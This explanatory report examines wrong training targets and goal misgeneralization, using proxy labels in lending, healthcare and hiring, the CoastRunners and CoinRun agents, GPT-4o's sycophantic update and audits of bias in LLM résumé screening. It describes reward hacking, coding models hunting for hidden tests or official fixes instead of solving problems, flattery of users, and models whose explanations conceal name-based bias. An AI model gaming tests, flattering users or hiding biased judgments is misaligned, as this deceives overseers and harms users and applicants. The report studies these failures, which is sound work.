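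Teams often settle this based on what data they have. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork at an American technology company. One of its subsidiaries, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers leads, the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Managers asked for better leads. The team decided that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions. CarCorp did have approximate credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and its analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval. So the team chose to predict whether a person's score was above 500. The models did little better than chance on people with scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

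The first target would have repeated dealers' past preferences, while the second could have excluded all borrowers below 500, including people some dealers would have financed. Passi and Barocas found that nobody explicitly debated these consequences. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a simulator for comparing targets in hiring, gives one reason. Developers may take the target as given and concentrate on data quality and accuracy, while managers may not know that the choice matters.

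Passi and Barocas call CarCorp's reasoning a chain of proxies, and the health score had one too. Its makers used need as a proxy for benefit, and cost as a proxy for need. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost replaces only the second proxy. This still relies on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most, which may be false for people whom extra nursing can no longer help much.

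### Choosing a label for hiring

An employer that wants people who do good work faces a similar choice:

| Label | What an error-free record would show | Who has a label |
|---|---|---|
| Was hired | Whom the company chose | Every applicant |
| Stayed a year | Who remained, for whatever reason | Only people it hired |
| Was rated highly | What managers thought of the work | Only people it hired who stayed until a review |

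The label "stayed a year" is the most like cost. Payroll records it accurately, but it also depends on pay, commuting, childcare and how colleagues treat people. Suppose a company hires 100 equally good workers from each of two groups and gives most of the night shifts to group B. After a year, 80 people from A and 60 from B remain. A model trained on this label will rank applicants from A higher if it can distinguish the groups, and ten more years of payroll data will show the same difference. The label is reasonable if the employer only wants lower turnover, although changing the shifts might work better.

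"Was rated highly" is closer to the right kind of label because it at least concerns the work. Managers' ratings may be biased, but the company can improve them, for example by having several people judge work samples with the names removed. "Was hired", the label in Ted's screener, covers every applicant and costs nothing to collect, which probably explains much of its appeal.

An employer could test any of these labels the way Obermeyer and colleagues tested cost. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends checking whether a proposed target predicts related outcomes. For example, the employer could compare the two groups' sales or error rates among employees with the same predicted chance of staying. If people from B did better at the same score, the label would be understating their performance. The test requires a second measure without the same flaw, which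 many jobs don't have.

The algorithm's written goal was to predict total cost, while health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The researchers and the manufacturer tried a repair that changed the target and kept the patients, inputs and training process the same. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as changing "the data we feed the algorithm", but they replaced the cost column with a different one rather than correcting its entries.

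## Game-playing agents with a wrong reward and with narrow training

Hospital and employer records make it hard to tell a wrong target from poor training, because few of them contain an independent measure of who needed care or who was good at the job. In a video game, researchers write the goal and generate the situations in which a system learns, so they can deliberately get one wrong while keeping the other right.

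These experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives numbers called rewards. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely.

### A boat that scored by going in circles

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human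 players.

The boat has become a standard example of specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected about 60 such cases in *Specification gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a score would count this as a success.

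They attribute the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a distant goal. Shaping is safe if it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the reward for each step is Φ(new position) − Φ(old position), where Φ measures progress along the course. A boat that circles back to its starting point then gets a total reward of zero. CoastRunners instead rewarded the boat for hitting the same targets each time it circled.

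Better training on the same reward makes this kind of failure worse. Suppose a perfect run of the course earns 100 points, and perfect circling in the lagoon earns 120 in the same time. A clumsy agent might get 50 points on the course but only 30 in the lagoon, where it has to reach each target just as it reappears. At first, training will improve the agent's racing. Once its timing is good enough to earn more points in the lagoon, further training will lead it to leave the course. The score rises throughout, so a chart of the reward would not show the problem.

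*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar sequence in language models. Early in training, responses that earn a high reward are also better. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of responses that the evaluator has rarely seen and may score wrongly.

OpenAI suggested three remedies for the boat's behavior: having the agent imitate human players, asking people to judge its runs, and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. All three change what the agent learns to aim for. Imitation would probably work in CoastRunners, because almost everyone who plays tries to finish the race. It works poorly when the people being imitated are biased, as they were at St George's.

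### A coin that was always on the right

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that failed even though its reward was correct. They used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

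The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which varied in almost everything except the coin's position. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so it had kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

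They also made the wall passable to test whether the agent had learned to head for the wall or simply to move right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned something slightly different. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no real difference to them.

A footnote in the paper distinguishes the two failures by how well the agent scores on the reward it was trained on. An agent that games a wrong reward scores well, as the boat did, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly because it is pursuing something else.

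Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and using more such levels helped further. Even a few of these levels can matter because, whenever running right misses the coin, only an agent that goes for the coin is rewarded. Suppose an agent that always runs right never dies and hits a randomly placed coin by accident half the time. Its average reward is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9, compared with 10 for an agent that always goes for the coin.

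Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm. When they spread coins evenly over just the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect them anywhere. They also tested the original agent with an invisible coin. Its reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been running into coins by accident.

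A little variety is not always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

Designers also have to know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to automate part of this choice by selecting training situations in which the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible. For an agent that always runs right, these would include levels with the coin somewhere else. The method needs a correct reward, since otherwise it would measure the wrong shortfall.

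### Training levels that fit both goals

In every original training level, reaching the coin also meant reaching the right-hand end. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) express this with two reward functions, *R* for reaching the coin and *R*′ for reaching the end. Because *R* = *R*′ throughout the training data, adding more levels of the same kind could not settle which one the designers meant.

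A standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels that had the coin in random places. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and pits.

Their own agent first explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. An algorithm then produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to *R* and *R*′. A person looked at a picture representing each goal and chose the coin. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued both goals, with no person choosing between them, got the coin in 65.42%.

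The company Aligned AI led this study of its own proprietary algorithm, so the result needs independent confirmation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a more than fourfold improvement, but they are comparing each agent's margin over the crude program. The success rate rose by about 12.6 percentage points, and the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. They also write in the abstract that the agent uses no new reward information. It received no new rewards from the game, but the person told it which goal was right by choosing between two pictures.

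When several goals fit the training data, it is hard to predict which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then gave them new choices between pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent and depended more on shape than on colour. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features. But colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

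CoinRun is an implementation failure if "the goal given to the system" means its reward function. Shah and colleagues take this view, arguing that the feedback was correct but underspecified, meaning that several goals were consistent with it. They associate such cases with inner alignment, and specification gaming with outer alignment. Krakovna and colleagues had earlier defined a task specification to include the choice of training environment. By that definition, always putting the coin on the right was a specification mistake. Four people, including Victoria Krakovna, worked on both papers.

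In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use "underspecified" to describe goals that are misspecified because people can interpret them in several ways, so the word also does not show whether a failure is one of specification or implementation.

### A company whose experienced engineers were all men

A résumé screener trained on data from a company that had hired mostly men can fail in the same way as the CoinRun agent. Being a man is irrelevant to the job, and the right-hand wall has no value in the game, but either can coincide with success during training.

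In an extreme case, a company might have records of 500 experienced engineers, all men, who did well, and 500 beginners, all women, who did not. The labels are a manager's ratings, all of them accurate. A model could predict these labels perfectly by selecting experienced people or by selecting men. If it learns the second rule, it will reject experienced women who apply.

Now the company adds 20 experienced women to the training data, about 2% of the total. All of them did good work. The effect depends on whether their managers say so:

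| Training data | Errors if the model selects experienced people | Errors if it selects men |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 people | 0 | 0 |
| With 20 experienced women, rated fairly | 0 | 20 |
| With 20 experienced women, wrongly rated as failures | 20 | 0 |

The new records have the same effect as the moved coins in CoinRun if the ratings are fair, but if the ratings are biased, records of the same women make the model more likely to learn the wrong rule. CoinRun always gave a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, wherever it was. To match the biased company, the researchers would have had to move the coin but keep rewarding the agent for reaching the wall. More varied levels would then have taught it to run to the right.

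The test in Langosco and colleagues' footnote also distinguishes these two screeners. A model that copies biased ratings will match new ratings from the same managers, just as the boat got a high score. A model that learned from accurate ratings to select men will start making obvious errors once experienced women join the company.

Shah and colleagues cite a similar failure in medical imaging, where a skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They interpret the classifier as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting rulers. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about attributing goals to ordinary classifiers, because it is hard to tell whether one has the wrong goal or lacks an ability. It is also hard to tell with a résumé screener, since it only returns a score.

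Accurate labels can also leave it unclear what a model has learned to predict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model trained to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what a human engineer would say about the code. The two predictions match in training but differ when the code would fool the engineer. Similarly, a résumé screener trained on managers' accurate ratings could learn to predict either good work or managers' opinions.

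### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong in training.

OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning, combining several reward signals. These measure things such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

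An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have a weight of *w* and the primary signal has a weight of 1 − *w*, the honest response scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* in total and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The honest response scores higher until *w* reaches one-third. Above that, training favours the flattering response, although neither signal has changed.

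The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but the combined reward failed to express that intention. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared a weakness with the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well.

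OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This is more likely a wrong reward than narrow training, but the evidence comes only from OpenAI. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and does not say how much weight each signal had. It also says newer data and changes to memory may have contributed.

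### Both failures in recent language models

Much of the recent research on wrong rewards concerns coding models, which can pass a set of tests without writing a program that works. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this by giving models one set of tests and judging the finished program on another. It also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited loopholes from 0.6% to 13.9%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses eight test settings, five of which involve tasks other than programming.

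*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave leading coding models difficult problems in an environment designed to prevent cheating. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix or the computer for hidden tests. These attempts were most common on the hardest problems. The paper suggests that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, and that it persisted after the leaks were closed. If so, the two failures can occur together, because training rewarded copied answers and the habit carried over to an environment where copying no longer worked. But the study tested finished models without observing their training, and it left out the GPT and Qwen families.

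Other experiments have reproduced CoinRun's problem in text. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The labels were all correct, but the model learned to choose by position.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that would get worse at one set of questions as it got better at another. They taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then trained the model further on questions marked A, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%,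 but its accuracy on identical questions marked B fell from 40% to zero.

The reward was correct, and the model was still able to answer the questions. Training had selected Alice because she earned more reward on the training questions. In the paper's mathematical version, a model is a weighted mixture of fixed characters, and training moves all the weight to those with the highest average reward on the training tasks, regardless of how they behave elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues say that their artificial example may not closely resemble natural failures, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

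In CoastRunners, the written goal differed from the one people wanted, and OpenAI's proposed repairs would change the target. In CoinRun, the reward matched what the researchers wanted, and moving the coin in some training levels repaired the agent without changing that reward. Aligned AI's repair is harder to classify because a person chose between two targets. For GPT-4o, the combined reward did not match the behaviour OpenAI had described in its Model Spec. Restoring the old version removed the faulty update, and the company's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight would change the target.

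## Language models told to screen without bias

OpenAI's Model Spec says explicitly that the company's models should not flatter users, and an employer can likewise tell a language model to ignore applicants' race and sex. The employer can state the goal in a sentence, without any record of past hiring. Ted could not give his screener such an instruction because its goal came from a column of labels.

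### Screening without hiring records

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which they then teach to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers in a second stage called post-training. Neither stage requires an employer's records, but web text contains a lot about who does which jobs. Kenton and colleagues use web text as their example of data misspecification.

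An employer can screen applicants by sending a language model an instruction, a job description and a résumé, and asking for a score or a yes or no. The model gives every possible next word a probability. When its temperature setting is zero, it always outputs the most likely word. If changing only the name on a résumé lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the answer changes to "no" and the applicant doesn't get an interview.

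The other way to screen résumés is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts about similar things get lists that point in similar directions. The screener ranks résumés by their cosine similarity to the job description, which is 1 if two lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If each list is scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries. For a job description at (0.8, 0.6), a résumé at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and one at (1, 0) scores 0.8. Real embeddings have thousands of entries. The applicant's name is part of the text, so it shifts the embedding slightly.

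### Common names and rare ones

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models built on Mistral-7B, an open language model. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave each résumé first names associated with Black men, Black women, White men or White women, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest similarity to it and checked whether the groups were equally represented.

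White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

These percentages count tests, so they don't show how large the gaps were. Since the same résumé was ranked under every name, even a tiny but consistent shift in similarity could put one group's copies above the cutoff. The number of tests is also unclear. The paper describes 27 for race (three models across nine occupations), but 8.6% of 27 is not a whole number, so the figure probably pools more tests.

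The result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been responding largely to how common a name was, which suggests a different cause from prejudice in the web text. A real Black applicant with a rare name would still be at a disadvantage, because rarity would work as a proxy for race.

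### Scores, and yes or no

Models that answer a prompt have mostly shown other patterns. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned experience, education, skills and names to about 361,000 fictitious résumés. They asked five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3-70b, Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) to rate each one from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

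The differences were small. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher than White men, White women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, the chance of an interview would rise by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for White women, and fall by 1.4 for Black men. An audit that compared applicants only by race would have found almost no difference, because with equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants would average only about 0.07 points below White applicants.

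In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote pairs of applications that were identical except for the name and matched them to about 6,000 real job postings. Each model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to call the applicant. The table shows the gaps in percentage points for five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured White applicants or men.

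| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

For comparison, human recruiters favoured White names by 1.6 points in a field experiment at 108 large American firms, on which Gao and colleagues based their design. No model released after 2023 significantly favoured White applicants or men. The largest gaps favouring Black applicants and women were 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), respectively.

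The average gap between groups can be small even when a model's answers often change with the applicant's name. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applications in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or about 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out between the groups, but an individual applicant could still lose a call because of their name.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their 14 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, dates from 2023, and the evidence on it is mixed. They found that it favoured men, while An and colleagues found that it favoured women. The two studies used different résumés and names, and one asked for a score and the other for a yes or no. They may also have tested different versions of the model, since developers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

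Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. The wording of the job advertisement may also affect a model's judgments. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that most recent studies find a preference for women, but cites one in which ChatGPT picked up the masculine framing of advertisements in male-dominated fields. Unlike these studies, Wilson and Caliskan's test compared embeddings and never asked the models for an answer. Developers had tuned all three models for tasks such as finding relevant documents, and had also tuned one to generate text. The models may have had little or no training against discrimination.

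### Adding a real company to the prompt

Earlier researchers had found that a simple instruction against bias removed most of it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got the same result in short prompts, then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

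Every test included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another said that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision and ruled out discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check whether an unmet requirement was necessary or might exclude protected groups. The longest explained why favouring any group is unfair.

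In the short prompts, the gaps between groups were under 2 percentage points for all four open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect and change. Adding details about Meta widened the gap for one of them, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black applicants by 6–9 points. When Karvonen and Marks asked for a brief explanation before the answer, the gap disappeared, but it came back when they also asked for only the top 10% of applicants. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The largest gaps, all favouring Black applicants or women, were about 12 points on average across the four instructions and 15 points for particular combinations of model, context and instruction.

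Good behaviour in short prompts did not carry over to longer ones. This resembles goal misgeneralization, although nobody knows what goal the models had learned. Stricter screening may be a simpler explanation for part of the change. In the short prompts, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, so few decisions were close enough for a name to affect them. With the realistic details, Mistral Small accepted only 40%, so an existing preference would have shown up more often. Testing the short prompts with an equally strict cut-off would help to separate the two explanations.

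Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's description of its culture caused the gaps, since it mentions people from all backgrounds. When they deleted the passages about diversity, the gaps stayed about the same size.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet evaluated the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It accepted Williams, calling her military IT experience transferable, and rejected Baker, partly because he lacked experience at modern technology companies. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned either. An employer reading the explanations one at a time would not notice the bias, which appears only when the same résumé is submitted under different names.

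### Changing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the open models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Texts with White and Black names give slightly different activations, and the average difference defines a direction that can be used to estimate how strongly the model associates a text with one group or the other. The edit for race has four steps, which Karvonen and Marks apply at every layer:

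1. Run the model on texts that differ in the person's race, and calculate the average activations for each group, *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation so that the most variable entries do not dominate, and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b* = ½(⟨*r*₊, *u*⟩ + ⟨*r*₋, *u*⟩). The angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries.
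4. During screening, replace every activation *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the average reading along *u* is 3 for White names and 1 for Black names, so the midpoint is 2. The edit lowers a reading of 2.8 for a word in one applicant's résumé by 0.8 and raises a reading of 0.9 for a word in another's by 1.1, so both readings become 2. Everything at right angles to *u* stays the same. Karvonen and Marks do the same for sex. They make both corrections at once, so each reading lands exactly on its midpoint only if the two directions are at right angles.

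They chose the midpoint because setting the reading to zero stopped the Gemma 3 models from giving valid answers.

After the edit, the gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The directions came from artificial texts, most of them quite unlike the résumés, so the edit did not depend on the wording of the test. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, the models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit reduced the effect even of signs that nobody had listed, whereas Amazon's engineers could neutralise only the words they had noticed.

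The edit lowered models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Gemma 3 12B also accepted 67.0% of applicants in the realistic setting, up from 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the model had favoured one race by 12 points and one sex by 12 points, raising everyone to the rate of the best-treated group would have increased the average by only 12 points, less than the 13.5 observed. An employer using the edited model would need to set a new cut-off.

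Most employers could not use the edit on a commercial model, because the developer does not give customers access to its activations.

### Where the preference might come from

Web text may cause the preference, but if it were the main cause, base models should already have the preference. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares base models with post-trained ones in hiring tasks. In its regressions, the weight for Black applicants is −0.07 in base Gemma 3 and +0.04 in base GLM 4, so web text does not seem to push every model in the same direction.

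Another possibility is that developers tried to train discrimination out of their models and overcorrected. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suspected this after finding that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 22 gender biases across six models and three tasks, all favouring women. Every racial or ethnic bias it detected favoured a minority. The paper also suggests overcorrection, but as a hypothesis that still needs a clean test.

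*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) comes close to such a test. Its models chose between two applicants at a time, 70,800 times each. The table shows how much weight some of the applicants' characteristics carried in base models and in models that developers had tuned to follow instructions:

| Characteristic | Base models | Tuned models | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
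| Female | 0.025 | 0.136 | 5.5 times |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.094 | 4.9 times |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.072 | 2.1 times |
| Work experience | 0.064 | 0.403 | 6.3 times |
| Grades | 0.134 | 0.477 | 3.6 times |
| Technology skills | 0.094 | 0.494 | 5.3 times |

Tuning increased the advantage for women and Black applicants, which is consistent with overcorrection. But it also increased the weight on qualifications by similar amounts, and the base models already slightly favoured women and Black applicants, so much of the change may come from tuned models choosing less randomly. Tuning also doubled the penalty for disabled applicants, which is hard to explain as overcorrection in favour of disadvantaged groups. *Monocultural Biases* similarly found that post-training moved models towards Black applicants by 0.015 and women by 0.011, but against people over 40 by 0.036.

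Overcorrection could still explain these results if developers focused on race and sex and paid less attention to age and disability. Some evidence from a different kind of task suggests that tuning does not play a large role. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise in models' answers to prompts that mentioned a person's occupation and demographic group. Tuning generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups about the same.

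The third possible cause, a vague instruction, may add to the problem but probably doesn't account for most of it. "Do not discriminate" could mean ignoring race, but it could also reasonably be read as making up for a disadvantage. Karvonen and Marks's instruction to look for unnecessary requirements comes close to encouraging the second reading. But two of their four instructions explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups, and large gaps remained on average. Their edit then nearly closed the gaps without changing the instructions.

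To separate these causes, *Biases in the Blind Spot* suggests comparing a base model with its post-trained version, or varying the occupation. Ordinary stereotypes should favour men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, while overcorrection should favour women for both. The evidence is divided. An and colleagues found that women had the advantage in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, which suggests overcorrection. But Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, found that the bias against men was strongest in health care, which is closer to what stereotypes would predict.

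Base models make a weak comparison because they follow instructions poorly and give little weight to anything on the résumé. A developer could run a better test by post-training the same base model twice, once with its examples about discrimination and once without. If the preference for women and Black applicants appeared only in the first version, those examples would be the cause. Researchers could test the instruction against bias by running the same realistic prompts with no such instruction, a vague one and a precise one. All of Karvonen and Marks's tests included some instruction against bias, so the gaps they found do not show whether the instructions reduced bias slightly, had no effect or increased it.

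### Current models, and preferences nobody forbade

Wilson and Caliskan, like An and colleagues, tested models that are now old, so their figures mainly describe the past. More recent audits have found smaller gaps. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or sex in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, but some other recent models in their audit still favoured Black applicants, including GLM-5.1 (by 1.60 points).

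It is less clear whether the larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found persist. Gao and colleagues told their models only the firm, job title, location and posting date, so good results in that test do not show how the same models would behave when given a page about company culture and a strict limit on interviews. The 2026 OpenAI model they tested is also small.

Other faults are unrelated to race or sex. Roy and colleagues found that, when a model compares two résumés, their order significantly affects which one it picks. *Fragile preferences* found that order generally mattered more than gender or the name. It also found preferences between names chosen to avoid any cue about race. For example, Claude 3 Haiku picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons.

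*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people, even after controlling for quality. Larger models did this more. An applicant who used the same model as the employer would therefore have an advantage. The three causes above don't explain this preference, and none of Karvonen and Marks's four instructions mentions who wrote the résumé. An employer could add instructions about authorship and the order of applicants, but only after someone had noticed those problems.

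A model that treats groups equally can still choose the less qualified candidate, and an instruction to avoid bias does not address that error. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models chose between two candidates, one of whom was always clearly better qualified. Most models chose that candidate more than 95% of the time when the résumés differed a lot, but many did so less than 90% of the time when the résumés were most alike.

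### People who follow the advice

Many employers have a person review the model's recommendations, hoping the reviewer will catch its mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online, who completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. The recommendations came from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled.

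For high-status jobs, participants who saw no AI recommendations chose more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, modelled on the embedding systems from the 2024 study, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

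The 90% figure needs careful interpretation, because even someone who always followed the AI had to choose one candidate it had not recommended. The effect was still very large. Without recommendations, each qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of selection. When the AI favoured White candidates, a White candidate's chance rose to about 95% and a non-White candidate's fell to about 55%.

Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor followed them to some extent. Hiring experience did not seem to help. Before screening, some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. The test appeared to make them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

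The study probably overstates how often a recruiter would follow bad advice. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by agreeing with the AI, and it never recommended the unqualified candidate. Participants also weren't choosing future colleagues. But a model's preference for certain names matters most when candidates are similarly qualified, which is also when a reviewer has the least reason to overrule it.

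For an employer who wants race and sex ignored, a prompt that only asks for good candidates leaves out part of the goal. Karvonen and Marks's most explicit instructions included that part by forbidding the model to favour any group. If the instruction is the goal, the gaps that remained were implementation failures. Kenton and colleagues would also count the training data and rewards as part of the specification, so a fault in either would make the same gaps a specification failure. Adding an instruction changes the written goal, while the internal edit changes how the trained model uses what it reads, without changing the goal, the data or the training.

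## New York's audit rule and the meaning of "unbiased"

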